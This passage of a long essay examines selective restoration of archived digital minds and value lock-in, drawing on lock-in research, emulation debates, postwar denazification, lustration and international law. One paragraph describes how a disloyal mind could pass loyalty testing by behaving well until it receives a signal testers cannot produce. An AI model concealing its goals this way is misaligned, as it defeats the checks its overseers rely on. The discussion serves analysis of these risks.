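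Majority votes could remove random drift. If each of 101 copies has a 30% chance of drifting to the wrong answer, and they drift independently, the majority will be wrong less than once in 50,000 votes. But an argument that would mislead the original mind will probably mislead all its copies, and adding more copies will not help.

The third step is defence. An institution that already had military and economic dominance could use loyal AI systems as soldiers, police and engineers, so it would not depend on anyone who might rebel. It could also afford to watch everybody. In 2022, computing power that probably matched or exceeded a human brain's cost about $10 an hour to rent. Finnveden and colleagues think less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as the institution could stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space.

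They consider the first and third steps solid and the second less certain. They know of no credible objection to total stability but cannot rule out every source of drift. Still, they think an institution could probably eliminate almost all the internal drift it wanted to. They are most confident about a society that stays on Earth for millions of years, since it could stagnate. They think even a trillion years of stability is probably possible, unless aliens intervene.

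The third step looks weaker in the restoration scenario. Finnveden and colleagues say their main uncertainty about defence is cybersecurity, because a single hack might do worldwide damage where power is centralised. A society that has just lost most of its members to an attack on its computers has direct evidence of that danger. Filling its government with copies of one mind makes the next attack easier, because the copies all have the same weaknesses.

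### Why earlier regimes changed

Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in is possible, even though past regimes that tried to last forever did not, because the causes of past change could disappear. Foreign powers destroyed many states, including Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years, but a world government would have no foreign enemies. New technologies also changed values. Agriculture probably made people more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped to spread Protestantism. Such changes would stop once people had invented everything important, and a dominant power might be safe from them much sooner. Coups usually need help from soldiers or officials, and loyal AI systems in those roles would refuse.

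Digital minds most directly remove ageing and death as causes of change. Finnveden and colleagues cite Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite Anders Sandberg's analysis, which suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. Both could be right if most dictators fall before they die of old age, but the few regimes that outlive their founders change course under successors. In that case, immortality would do little to keep a ruler in power without protection against coups and wars.

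A reader commenting on MacAskill's forum summary of his 2025 essay argued that values will change more slowly once technological, economic and demographic changes slow down, because those changes cause much of the change in values. A restored population might have hardly any demographic change, because nobody in it has to die or be born. If societies' opinions change mainly because new generations replace old ones, as in Kiley and Vaisey's second account of opinion change, such a population might keep much the same opinions for centuries without anyone enforcing them.

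### Replacing copies before they drift

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) described a method for preventing drift well before *AGI and Lock-in*. Shulman uses "superorganisms" to mean groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

A superorganism would first test copies of a saved emulation with psychological examinations, staged situations and direct inspection of the software. Once it knew the emulation's loyalties, it could staff an army, a police force and a bureaucracy with copies from the same snapshot. It would delete each copy after a short period of work, before experience could change the copy's views, and start a fresh one from the snapshot. Shulman thinks there might be one such copy for each of the other residents.

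Some people might accept deletion because they share Parfit's view of survival. For them, being replaced by a copy made the night before might be no worse than forgetting an evening out. Others might accept it for a cause, as soldiers do. Shulman also argues that a group could raise output, perhaps severalfold, by saving a worker at its most alert, starting a copy for each short task and deleting that copy afterwards. He therefore expects superorganisms to dominate an unregulated market.

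The method would preserve whatever values the snapshot held. Shulman writes that a government could use it to enforce a liberal democratic constitution, to ban weapons of mass destruction, or to make totalitarianism permanent. Two hostile countries could also use it to check that both were obeying a treaty. Their joint inspection teams would regularly revert to saved snapshots, so neither country would need to fear that inspectors were collecting secrets for an attack.

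Under this system, the restorer maintains the change by restoring minds repeatedly. After adjustment for noise, the Dutch surveys imply that a group's difference from the average shrinks by about 1.5% a year, which would leave only about 1% of it after 300 years. If the restorer returned every instance to its original snapshot once a year, the group would never lose more than about 1.5% of its difference. A mind that ran a hundred times faster than a human might need resetting every four days.

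Each reset is also another chance to select which minds to restore. A thousand instances that restart weekly require 52,000 restorations a year. Suppose the population starts with 600 A minds and 400 B minds, and every week the restorer creates 5% more instances per B mind than per A mind. The first week raises B's share only from 40% to 41.2%, which few people would notice. B has a majority after nine weeks and more than 90% after 54. Anyone who took over the process and preferred A could reverse the change just as quickly, so control of the resets would matter more than the result of the first restoration.

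### Hanson's reply

In *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011), Hanson answered that sharing values is harder and less useful than Shulman supposed. He pointed out that both evolution and human organisations produce strong shared values mostly on a small scale. Members of a team or firm usually share more values than citizens of a nation do. If sharing values were easy and very useful, we would expect large groups to do it more.

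Values may be hard to separate from the rest of a mind. Hanson suspected that Shulman instead pictured them as a small file, easily copied into every part of a large system. Parts of a system that adapt to different conditions may also develop different values, and finding and removing these differences could take a lot of work. Even people who want exactly the same things can coordinate badly.

Using one template for everybody would also make a society slower to innovate. If one copy spends five years repairing power stations while another spends five years learning to treat damaged minds, there may be no way to combine what they have learned in a single mind. A society that ran only short-lived copies of one mind would have to choose a template that was good at the average job, and that template might be much worse at each job than a specialist. Hanson also argued that humans already fit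 well into loyal teams, so selecting for more loyalty would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility.

He thought property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the benefits more cheaply. Before being copied, an emulation could agree that each copy would start with certain resources and stop running when it could no longer pay its costs. Emulations would need property rights anyway to protect them from theft by copies of other minds, and applying those rights between copies of the same mind would cost little extra. He later added that workers copied from the same intensively trained emulation would find it easier to share values, but he saw no reason to expect this to increase larger-scale coordination much.

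These objections are stronger against Shulman's prediction about markets than against the possibility of lock-in. A firm that wastes its workers' experience will lose customers, but a restorer with the only working computers has no competitors. Finnveden and colleagues similarly note that a dominant institution could get by with very inefficient methods.

The restorer also wouldn't need to reset everybody. The police and the archive's guards could restart every week while engineers and doctors kept learning under their supervision. But a guard with a week's experience might not understand what an engineer with thirty years' experience was doing. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that such supervisors would only need to recognise and prevent catastrophic actions. The guards might then be able to stop an engineer from shutting down the power supply, but they would find it harder to spot a gradual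 change in who had access to the archive.

### Minds that keep learning

Hanson returned to the subject in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), his review of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. He argued that immortality does not make values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change a lot. People change during their lives, and even software, which never dies, keeps changing and tends to "rot". He concluded that lock-in would need a power that kept its own values stable and took over the world, and he doubted that one would arise.

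A stored snapshot's values don't change, but a mind in use has to learn, and Finnveden and colleagues accept that learning could change its values. Human values seem to consist of many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and if AGI systems are similar, new knowledge might sometimes change what they want. This complexity makes a whole mind the best place to store values, but it also makes them harder to keep fixed while the mind learns.

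Concepts can change too. The B minds might adopt a rule against changing anyone without consent. Once minds could merge, the B minds would have to decide whether a merged mind can consent for both of the minds that formed it. After a few such decisions, they might still support the rule but mean something quite different by it. Asking a fresh copy of the original mind would help only if that copy could understand the new situation without going through the same changes.

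*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that organisms have goals of their own because they have to keep themselves alive, whereas AI systems get their goals from their users. If this remains true, an archive of AI systems would preserve different ways of carrying out instructions, and lock-in would depend mostly on who gave the instructions. Emulated humans would not get their goals from users, so the learning objection is stronger for archives of them.

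### Could reflection undo the selection?

If minds with different starting points arrive at similar values after enough thought, the choice of whom to restore matters less. A society of A minds and a society of B minds might disagree for a thousand years and then reach the same conclusions. This might happen if there are moral truths that careful thinkers tend to discover. Finnveden and colleagues take this possibility seriously, and accept that their claim would then hold only for institutions that refused to investigate some philosophical questions.

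MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that such convergence is unlikely even under reasonably good conditions. MacAskill and Assadi explain in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) how a single ruler could prevent it. An immortal dictator might learn what is right and not care, or might arrange never to hear a good argument, knowing it would change their mind. Rulers could also commit their resources in advance, so that changing their minds later would have no effect.

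A restorer could prevent convergence less noticeably by choosing minds that are unlikely to change sides. Before a restoration, the restorer could run a private copy of each of the 400 B minds for ten subjective years and expose it to every argument for A. If 100 of the copies changed sides, the restorer could leave their originals in storage and restore the other 300. On the first day, the 300 would hold the same opinions as the 100 left in storage, so a survey would show nothing unusual, but they would be less likely to change their opinions later.

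Testing a mind with ten years of arguments cannot show what it would think after a thousand years, or after an event that the restorer did not imagine. Finnveden and colleagues also describe how a disloyal mind could pass the test by behaving well until it received a signal that the testers could not produce, such as the solution to a mathematical problem that is very hard to solve but easy to check.

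### From ten years to ten thousand

MacAskill's 2025 essay argues against the view that, short of extinction, the effects of present actions will eventually fade. He compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always stops with the ball in one slot. History might settle this way if a dominant power wrote a constitution, built an AGI with the goal of enforcing it, and stored copies of the AGI in many places. The power could reload the original AGI to check the enforcers whenever they might have drifted. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever a court disagreed about the US Constitution.

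He also imagines that Stalin had been able to upload himself in the 1950s and fill the Politburo, the police and the army with his own copies. He thinks such a regime could have lasted indefinitely without outside interference. This is close to the most extreme form of selective restoration, with many instances of one lineage and no opponents. But Finnveden and colleagues point out that people partly want things for themselves, so the copies might still have fallen out, since each would have wanted to be the ruler.

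A regime would not need all these technologies from the start. Rulers who are secure for ten years could use that time to make themselves secure for another twenty, then forty, and so on, a process MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". Ten such periods would add up to 10,230 years. But this works only if the chance of losing power declines from one period to the next. If it were 10% in every period, the rulers would get through all ten only 35% of the time and would almost certainly fall eventually. If it started at 10% and halved each period, they would have an 81% chance of never falling.

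The first wave of restored minds could use a temporary majority to begin this process by building the surveillance system, writing the rules for resets and choosing the archive's guards. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that regimes would find it much easier to guarantee permanent loyalty from AI supporters than from humans. They add that advanced AI might make it possible to enforce an agreement indefinitely, even if both sides came to regret it. A power-sharing deal that A and B minds made in the first difficult month could therefore stay in force after the reasons for it had gone.

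MacAskill expects about a third of the variance in the future's value to disappear this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking control. He and Assadi wrote in 2026 that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. These are personal estimates, and they depend heavily on AGI arriving soon and power becoming concentrated as a result. Hanson questioned the second assumption in a 2022 review. MacAskill also proposes a "long reflection", a safe period in which people would debate what a good society is before doing anything irreversible, but Hanson argues that any central power strong enough to protect such a debate might itself bring about lock-in. A caretaker government that promised to keep a society unchanged until everyone was back from the archive would carry the same risk.

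### What selective restoration adds

Lock-in could happen without a catastrophe if a government built loyal AI systems from scratch and left everyone else running. Selective restoration, however, offers a quick way to narrow the range of values among the powerful while no opponents are awake. A restorer would only have to leave people in storage, whereas Stalin spent years purging his party.

That narrowing lasts only if the restorer also controls later restorations, because a rival with the archive and some hardware could bring back the A minds. The restorer must also control the creation of new minds, since the B minds might have children or build AI systems that come to favour A. And the B minds' own values must not change, which requires frequent resets, a population that hardly changes its mind, or a ban on the ideas most likely to change it. A restorer who controls only later restorations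 may make the narrowing last a long time, but it could still be reversed.

The rule for later restorations could sometimes preserve itself. *Eigenism* (2026) proposes that a future society should restore dormant minds in proportion to the evidence that their return would preserve and increase the wellbeing they share with others. It argues that this would favour minds that keep other minds recoverable and safe, and give everyone a reason to behave well now. The restored minds would then tend to keep the rule. But someone has to judge the evidence. B minds who sincerely believed that A's policies caused suffering could apply the same rule and leave every A mind in storage. Each new generation of judges would then be minds that earlier judges had approved.

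### Deleting the archive

As long as the A minds' snapshots survive, someone can restore the original mix of 600 A minds to 400 B minds. The A minds would return with their old opinions even after a thousand years of B government. They would not get back their property or positions, and if the B minds had multiplied to 100,000 instances, 600 A minds would have little influence. But a later society that wanted to undo the selection would at least know whom to restore, and could ask them what they wanted.

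Even a small yearly chance of restoration adds up over a long period. If there is a 1% chance each year that those in power decide to restore the A minds, there is a 63% chance that it happens within a century and a 99% chance within five centuries. Deleting the snapshots would end that possibility. If those in power are equally likely to delete them in any given year, deletion and restoration are equally likely to happen first. Deletion is more final, because a later government could put restored A minds back in storage but could not bring back a mind after every snapshot of it was gone.

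Deleting the archive would remove the chance to correct the mistake by restoring the people who were left out, and it would destroy the best evidence that there was a selection. It would not by itself lock in B's values, since the remaining minds could come to favour A on their own. Lock-in could also happen with the archive intact, if nobody in power ever wanted to open it.

Lack of space is a better excuse for leaving minds in storage than for deleting them, although storage is not free. At the 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes per human brain estimated earlier, one snapshot each for a million people would take up 1.3 to 2.6 zettabytes, and ten years of monthly snapshots would take up 120 times as much without compression. A restorer might genuinely need to delete some of these. Keeping one snapshot of each mind would save more than 99% of the space without losing any lineage, and deleting those last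 snapshots too would save less than 1% more. The choice of which date to keep would still decide which opinions survived.

The methods that protect a regime's values would also protect its opponents' snapshots. If independent groups kept copies in several countries, a restorer would have to find and destroy every one, and could never be sure it had succeeded. A world government with complete surveillance might manage it. Otherwise, neglect may be a greater danger than deliberate destruction, as it was for the early cryonics clients whose relatives stopped paying. An intact archive can also become useless if the last people who know the encryption keys die or nobody maintains the software that can run the minds.

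## When is it wrong to restore some minds and not others?

If the surviving machines have room for only fifty thousand of a million stored minds, the other 950,000 will stay in the archive whatever the restorer does, so leaving a mind there cannot always be wrong. Whether it is wrong depends largely on what a stored mind is. If it is a person whose life has been interrupted, leaving it unrestored resembles withholding rescue, but if it is only a very detailed plan for a person, the restorer is deciding whom to create.

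### An interrupted life

In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, the philosopher Anders Sandberg describes death as the irreversible stopping of experience and identity. By this definition, a stored mind is not dead as long as its snapshot survives and somebody could run it, because the stopping can still be reversed.

Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, build a legal argument on the same distinction. They think a future AI system could be a legal person and still have a compulsory off-switch, because switching a system off while saving its complete state takes away its liberty but not its existence. They compare this to dreamless sleep, and note that states already restrict liberty for public safety, for example through quarantine. But they treat a suspension that never ends as equivalent to deletion, so they suggest regular reviews at which the government might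 have to justify keeping the system off.

Alexander and Simon are considering dangerous systems. Most archived minds would be in storage because of a disaster, not because they had threatened anybody, so a restorer would need a different justification for leaving them there. They also think a suspended system loses no future opportunities, which is too optimistic for a mind with a family. After twenty years in storage, it would find its children grown up and its job gone.

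A stored mind might also never wake. If the archive has a 1% chance of failing each year, a mind stored for twenty years has an 18% chance of being lost. Schwitzgebel argues that anyone who secretly deleted a backup of Shriya, his imaginary AI person, would wrong her by putting her at risk, even if she never needed the backup. A stored mind is worse off than Shriya because it has nothing except the backup.

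### A person who might exist

*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) considers a theory that leads to the opposite view, in which restoring a saved state can end one unique history and start a successor with only a reconstruction of the earlier mind's past. If the theory is right, the victims of the attack are dead, and the restorer can only make new people who resemble them.

Bostrom and Shulman propose that two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if they came into existence differently. A restored mind would therefore matter as much as one that had never stopped, despite being a copy. But the principle does not settle the status of a mind in storage, which has no experiences and does nothing.

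Another approach bases a stored mind's claim to restoration on how likely it is to return. Courts do something similar with missing people, whom they usually presume dead after some years without news. Unlike a court, the restorer largely controls the chance of return, and could weaken a mind's claim just by deciding not to restore it. It makes more sense to ask whether the mind would return if somebody tried to restore it.

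A restorer can act without first settling whether the archive contains people or only plans. Bradley and Saad (2025) hold in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that a system merits moral consideration if there is a non-negligible chance that it has interests that matter in their own right. A restorer who was 90% sure that the archive contained only plans would still have to take seriously the 10% chance that it contained 950,000 people.

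Keeping the snapshots is the obvious precaution. Bostrom and Shulman recommend it for the most advanced AI systems, and think it might be reasonable to spend about 0.1% of the cost of running a system on storing it. The AI company Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Claude Opus 3, retired in January 2026, was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Keeping a model's weights preserves less than a snapshot of a working mind would, and nobody knows whether these models have interests.

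### The non-identity problem

If stored minds are only possible people, it is hard to say whom a biased restoration would harm. Parfit found the same difficulty in decisions about future generations, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains it. Many people accept that "what is bad must be bad for someone". But who is born depends on exactly when each conception happens, and almost any large change in policy alters that timing.

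Suppose a community uses up its natural resources, so that life becomes much worse after two centuries. If it had conserved them, people would have met and had children at different times, and those who now live with the shortages would never have existed. If their lives are worth living, using up the resources was not worse for them, yet it still seems wrong.

A restorer who runs only the 400 B minds could likewise argue that the B minds are glad to be running and that the 600 A minds have no complaint because they do not exist. By this reasoning, a tyrant would do nothing wrong by choosing an entire population for its obedience, provided the minds had lives worth living.

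One reply is to give up the idea that a bad choice must be bad for somebody, and to judge outcomes by total wellbeing, whoever has it. On this view, the tyrant's choice can be wrong if a freer population would have been happier. But a very large population with low wellbeing can also count as better than a smaller, happier one. If a restorer can run either 100 minds with a wellbeing of 10 each or 1,100 minds with a wellbeing of 1 each, the totals are 1,000 and 1,100, so the larger population counts as better. Parfit called this kind of result the repugnant conclusion.

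Judging by totals also makes it unclear why the restorer should run different minds. In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2017) imagines a choice between emulating one person's life many times, identically, and emulating the lives of many different people. Copying one emulation would probably be cheaper than scanning more brains, so if the lives are equally valuable, making copies is more efficient. Bostrom and Shulman hold that, other things being equal, two runs of the same program contain twice as much experience as one. If that is all that matters, a restorer could fill the machines with copies of the happiest mind in the archive. These copies would diverge after being restored, unlike the identical lives in Kent's example. But if stored minds are people, every extra copy takes the place of someone else who is waiting to be restored.

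Other philosophers reply that a choice can wrong people without making them worse off, or can be wrong because of the intentions behind it. These replies fit the tyrant's case better, since the wrong seems to lie in choosing people for their obedience.

Restoration also differs from conception in that a restorer who waits a year can still run the same mind, while a couple who wait a year will have a different child. The restorer can therefore put some minds off without ruling them out.

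### Who could complain?

The minds left out have the most obvious complaint, at least if they are people. Most minds must wait because places are scarce, but that doesn't explain why some have no chance. If the million minds are split 60 to 40 between A and B, a lottery for fifty thousand places gives every mind a 5% chance. Restoring only B minds raises each B mind's chance to 12.5% and reduces each A mind's chance to zero.

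Deleting the A minds would be much worse than leaving them in storage. Biostasis, a website that advocates cryonics, makes a similar distinction. Respecting someone's wish not to be preserved requires only leaving them alone, whereas thawing someone already preserved ends any chance of revival.

The restored minds may also have a complaint. Suppose a B mind wakes up, finds that almost everybody agrees with it, and concludes that its side won the argument. Nobody tells it that the restorer left the other side in storage. It may vote, choose a career and bring up children based on that mistake, and never learn why its A friends are missing. Yet it can't easily claim to be worse off, because after a fair lottery it would probably still be in the archive. So its complaint has to be that the restorer deceived and used it. Bradley and Saad accept that an act can wrong someone without harming them,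 as when someone exposes another person to undue risk but no harm results.

The public's complaint is that selective restoration decides elections in advance. After workers in East Germany rose against their government in 1953, Bertolt Brecht wrote a poem asking whether it would not be simpler for the government to dissolve the people and elect another. A restorer could actually do this. The few A minds in the new population could still campaign and vote, but the B minds would be certain to win, and the result would reflect only what the restorer had wanted.

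A fair objection is that no public has a right to a particular mixture of opinions. Governments change their electorates through immigration and schooling, and the elections that follow can still be legitimate. Whether selective restoration is wrong may depend on the restorer's purpose. A restorer who runs the engineers first because the power has failed, and accidentally creates a B majority, has not selected minds for how they would vote. But once the restorer notices, letting that majority rewrite the constitution before the others return would be much harder to defend.

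### If everybody is restored later

Restoring the A minds after a week, before anyone has voted, would undo most of the wrong done to the public. The B minds would have been mistaken about their society for a few days.

After twenty years, the A minds would have their votes back, but the public would still have its complaint because the laws, appointments and contracts of those years would remain in force. If the B minds had also made the constitution hard to amend, the returning majority might be unable to change it. To put this right, the society would have to reopen the decisions it had made while most of its members were in storage.

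The restored B minds would learn the truth, but they would have spent twenty years acting on a false belief. The restorer could have avoided this by telling them on the first day who was missing and why. But this alone would not have protected the public, because a fully informed B majority could have passed the same laws.

The minds left out would still have a smaller complaint, because they would have missed twenty years with people they loved and faced the risk that the archive would fail.

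### The case for choosing by values

The best argument for choosing by values is that it could benefit the minds left in storage. They will return only if the first wave keeps the machines running and goes on restoring people. Suppose a random group of fifty thousand has an 80% chance of doing this, and a group chosen for its willingness to cooperate has a 95% chance. Choosing the cooperative group would then save an average of 142,500 more of the 950,000 minds left behind. A stored mind that cared only about its own return should want the restorer to choose that group, even if the mind was not cooperative enough to be included.

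The percentages are invented, but the idea that values can determine whether a community survives has some experimental support. In the simulations by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, the prospects of a community of AI agents changed abruptly when about a quarter of them had weakened benevolence. It is unclear whether digital minds would behave like those agents.

Bostrom and Shulman think we should prefer to create minds whose preferences do not conflict strongly with those of the existing population, especially if the new minds will be powerful, so that an arrangement acceptable to nearly everybody remains possible. This advice is about creating minds, so it applies directly to an archive only if stored minds count as possible people rather than existing ones. If they already exist, restoring them is more like a rescue, and a rescuer would not normally leave somebody to drown because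 their preferences conflict with other people's.

A restorer could also justify leaving out the minds that caused the catastrophe. If twenty minds let the attacker in, restoring them could lead to a second attack that destroys the archive. Keeping them in storage would be milder than prison, because a stored mind does not suffer and the restorer can reverse the decision. Restoring the twenty from snapshots taken before the plot might not remove the risk. These earlier versions would not have done anything wrong yet, but they might go on to let an attacker in.

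Finally, a society that is just recovering may be too weak to defend itself in the usual ways. Established democracies sometimes restrict groups they think would abolish democracy. West Germany's constitutional court, for example, banned a neo-Nazi party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956. A restored society might have no working courts or police in its first months, so keeping its most determined enemies in storage could be its only defence.

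Scarcity alone does not justify choosing which minds to restore by their values. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if the energy one human needs for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, this would be a powerful reason to favour the digital minds when energy was short. A restorer following this reasoning would choose the minds that needed the least energy, whatever they believed. To justify choosing by values, the restorer needs evidence that the minds' values affect the recovery.

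### Denazification and lustration

Governments have often had to decide what to do with the supporters of a fallen regime. The Allies faced this problem in Germany in 1945, when the Nazi Party had more than eight million members. They began removing Nazis from positions of influence, a policy known as denazification.

In the American zone, a law of March 1946 made German tribunals responsible for denazification. About 13 million adults filled in a questionnaire, and more than three million of them were chargeable under the law. Amnesties covered most of these people, and the tribunals tried about 950,000. They classed some 1,650 as major offenders and 22,000 as offenders, who could lose their property and their vote and be sent to a labour camp. About half of those tried were classed as "followers", who usually paid a fine.

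The two most serious groups made up about 0.2% of the adults who filled in the questionnaire. In a society of a million minds, that would be fewer than 2,000. A restorer who left out every A mind would exclude 600,000.

The denazification tribunals made many mistakes. The law presumed that people who had held certain positions were guilty until they proved otherwise, so the accused collected testimonials from priests and neighbours, which Germans named "Persil certificates" after a washing powder. The tribunals also dealt with many minor cases first. By the time they reached the serious ones, the Cold War had begun and the American government wanted to finish quickly, so many of the worst offenders received lighter treatment.

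A 1951 West German law allowed most dismissed officials to return to public service. Manfred Görtemaker and Christoph Safferling report in *Die Akte Rosenburg* (2016) that 90 of the 170 lawyers who held senior posts in the justice ministry between 1949 and 1973 had belonged to the Nazi Party.

Surveys by the American military government found that satisfaction with denazification fell from 57% in March 1946 to 17% in May 1949. Over the same years, about half of Germans in the American zone still called National Socialism a good idea badly carried out. The tribunals had taken jobs away from many people without visibly changing what the public thought of National Socialism.

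West Germany nevertheless became a stable democracy. Removing the leaders may have been enough, or the occupation and the economic recovery may have mattered more. Nobody can separate these causes, because there was no otherwise identical country without denazification to compare it with. But the case counts against a restorer's claim that a society cannot recover if most of the old regime's supporters are present and can vote.

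After 1989, several formerly communist countries checked officials for links to the old secret police, a process called lustration. Czechoslovakia's 1991 law barred secret-police officers, informers and senior Communist officials from many public posts, but it did not stop them from voting or standing for parliament. In the first ten years, the authorities issued about 400,000 certificates to people who needed one for their jobs, and only about 3% of these recorded a link that the law covered.

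In *Lustration Systems and Trust* (2012), Susanne Choi and Roman David tested how such policies affect trust. They gave about 3,000 people in the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland descriptions of an imaginary official with a compromised past. Both dismissing the official and having the official confess increased trust in the government. If restored minds reacted similarly, a restorer might gain some of the benefits of exclusion by running the compromised minds and requiring them to say what they had done. But the experiment measured reactions to a short description, not whether anybody became safer.

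These policies mostly took away people's jobs. The people affected stayed alive and awake, and they could appeal, publish their side of the story and wait for the law to change. A restorer who has room for a mind can impose a similar restriction by running it but denying it access to the power supply and the archive. Leaving it in storage because of its opinions is a far heavier penalty than most former Nazis received.

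### Error, collective blame and self-interest

Even an accurate test will flag many innocent minds if the guilty are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 minds helped the attacker, and a test flags 95% of them but also 5% of the others. It will flag 19 guilty minds and 49 innocent ones. A restorer who leaves out all 68 will be wrong about 72% of them.

Secret-police files had similar problems. In 1992 Czechoslovakia's constitutional court removed people whom the secret police had listed as possible informers from the lustration law, because some of them might never have known they were listed. In 1991 a parliamentary commission accused Jan Kavan, a former dissident, of collaborating with the secret police. He cleared his name in court in 1996 and became foreign minister two years later. An archived mind could not clear its name this way, because it would not know it had been accused.

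Excluding minds for what they might do is harder to justify than excluding them for what they have done. Alexander and Simon support temporary suspension based on risk, but they admit that people may object most to this part of their proposal because it relies on estimates of what an AI person might do.

Blaming a group produces even more mistakes. Suppose 18 of the 20 guilty minds favoured A and two favoured B, making an A mind six times as likely to be guilty as a B mind. Leaving out all 600 A minds would exclude 582 (97%) that did nothing wrong, and the restorer would still be running the two guilty B minds.

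A restorer who favours B also gains power by deciding that A minds are dangerous, and may sincerely believe it. The American government changed its standards for denazification when it began to want West Germany as an ally. One test is whether the restorer would accept the same rule if a supporter of A were applying it. "Leave out anyone who helped the attacker" would probably pass, but "Leave out anyone whose policies would endanger the recovery" would not, because each side thinks the other's policies would do so.

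Leaving particular minds unrestored for a limited time because of what they did seems defensible if the evidence is good. Leaving minds out for their opinions is defensible only if those opinions would probably wreck the recovery that everybody depends on, and only until the danger has passed. Leaving them out to win the next election is not defensible, even if the restorer's policies are better.

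### What existing law forbids

Existing treaties protect human beings, and no court has decided how they would apply to an archive, so lawyers would have to argue by analogy. Article II of the 1948 Genocide Convention defines genocide as any of five acts committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnical, racial or religious group, in whole or in part, as such:

- killing members of the group
- causing them serious bodily or mental harm
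- deliberately inflicting conditions of life calculated to destroy the group physically
- imposing "measures intended to prevent births within the group"
- forcibly transferring its children to another group

Refusing to restore a group's minds could resemble different acts listed in the Genocide Convention, depending on whether a stored mind is already a person. If restoring a mind is like creating a person, a permanent ban on restoring the group's members resembles imposing measures to prevent births. In 1998, the international tribunal for Rwanda interpreted such measures to include sterilisation, forced birth control, separation of the sexes and bans on marriage. If a stored mind is already a person, denying it any hardware looks more like imposing destructive living conditions, and deleting it looks like killing.

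The other elements fit less well. Supporters of policy A are a political group, and the convention's drafters excluded political groups after a long dispute. The restorer must also intend to destroy the group. Neither wanting a B majority nor keeping A minds in storage with a real plan to restore them amounts to that intent. In 2007 the International Court of Justice held that a policy of making an area ethnically homogeneous is not in itself genocide. The convention would come much closer to applying if the restorer permanently left out a religious or ethnic group, intending it to disappear. Even then, failing to restore its members might not count as imposing a measure, but preventing others from restoring them probably would.

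Article 49 of the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 forbids an occupying power to deport protected civilians from occupied territory or transfer them by force, whatever its motive. It also forbids the power to move parts of its own civilian population into that territory. The International Court of Justice said in 2004 that this second ban covers organising or encouraging settlement as well as forcing people to move.

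This second ban resembles Bostrom and Shulman's scenario, in which an attacker empties another society's machines and fills them with different minds. If the attacker were a state occupying foreign territory and the minds were its own civilians, the purpose of the ban would clearly apply, but the attacker could still argue that starting new copies on captured hardware does not transfer anybody. An attacker who restored only the cooperative members of the conquered society would not be bringing in its own population. Leaving the others in storage would amount to deportation only if a court accepted that moving a mind from a running society into an archive counts as removal from territory. The article does not apply to a government that restores its own citizens at home.

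Part of Article 49 resembles a duty to restore. An occupying power may evacuate an area if the safety of the population or imperative military reasons require it, but it must bring the people home as soon as fighting in the area has ended. By analogy, a restorer could store minds during an emergency but would have to run them again afterwards.

The 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court prohibits the persecution of political groups. To count as persecution, an act must severely deprive people of fundamental rights, be connected with another crime under the statute, and be part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. Deleting all the A minds might meet these conditions if the law recognised them as people, but leaving them in storage for a few years to win an election probably would not.

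The public's complaint falls under a different treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Article 25 gives every citizen the right to vote in genuine elections, by universal and equal suffrage. If the A minds are still citizens in storage, an election without them does not have universal suffrage. If they lost their citizenship when they stopped running, the restorer can let every citizen vote and still decide the result beforehand by choosing which minds to restore.

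## Can restoration be made neutral?

A restorer who doesn't want to favour either side still has to decide which population to reproduce. A neutral restoration could mean bringing back the population as it was just before the catastrophe, running the archive as it stands, keeping the mix of opinions among the survivors, or running one instance of every lineage. These options produce nearly the same population if every lineage has one instance, backups are free and the catastrophe strikes at random, but they diverge when some minds can afford more backups than others.

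Suppose 600 A minds and 400 B minds are running, and the B minds are richer. Each A mind is the only instance of its lineage, while the B minds belong to 200 lineages with two instances each. All the B minds pay for monthly backups. Only 350 of the A minds can afford backups, and they make one a year. An attack then destroys all but 40 minds, which run on expensive machines in a distant city. Of these 40, 30 favour B.

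| Target | A minds | B minds | Share favouring B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population on the eve of the attack | 600 | 400 | 40% |
| Every mind in the archive | 350 | 400 | 53% |
| Survivors | 10 | 30 | 75% |
| Every archived lineage once | 350 | 200 | 36% |

Picking files at random would favour B even more. After ten years of backups, the archive would hold 3,500 snapshots of A minds and 48,000 of B minds, so B minds would get about 93% of the places.

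Restoring the population's mix from the eve of the attack offsets the effect of backup prices, but it can't bring back the 250 A minds that never had a backup. To return to 60 to 40, the restorer would have to leave 167 B minds in storage, or run everybody and add 250 second copies of A minds. A biased restorer would use the same methods, so the methods alone don't show whether a restoration was fair. Running the archive as it stands treats all stored minds alike, but turns a difference in wealth into a B majority. Running every lineage once holds back the second B instances, some of which may have lived separate lives for decades. Matching the survivors' mix makes the result depend on whom the attack happened to miss, though defenders of this approach could reply that only the survivors can agree to anything.

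### Why a vote cannot settle it

The society could vote on which target to use, but it would first have to decide who may vote. The survivors have a B majority, while the population before the attack had an A majority. Each electorate would probably choose a target that preserved its own majority.

Political theorists call the question of who belongs to a self-governing people, or demos, the boundary problem. The philosopher Robert Goodin (2007) called it the problem of constituting the demos. Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson (2021), in *The Problem(s) of Constituting the Demos*, quote his observation that if democratic theory doesn't specify who belongs, it permits any answer. A restorer could then assemble whatever electorate they liked without violating democratic principles.

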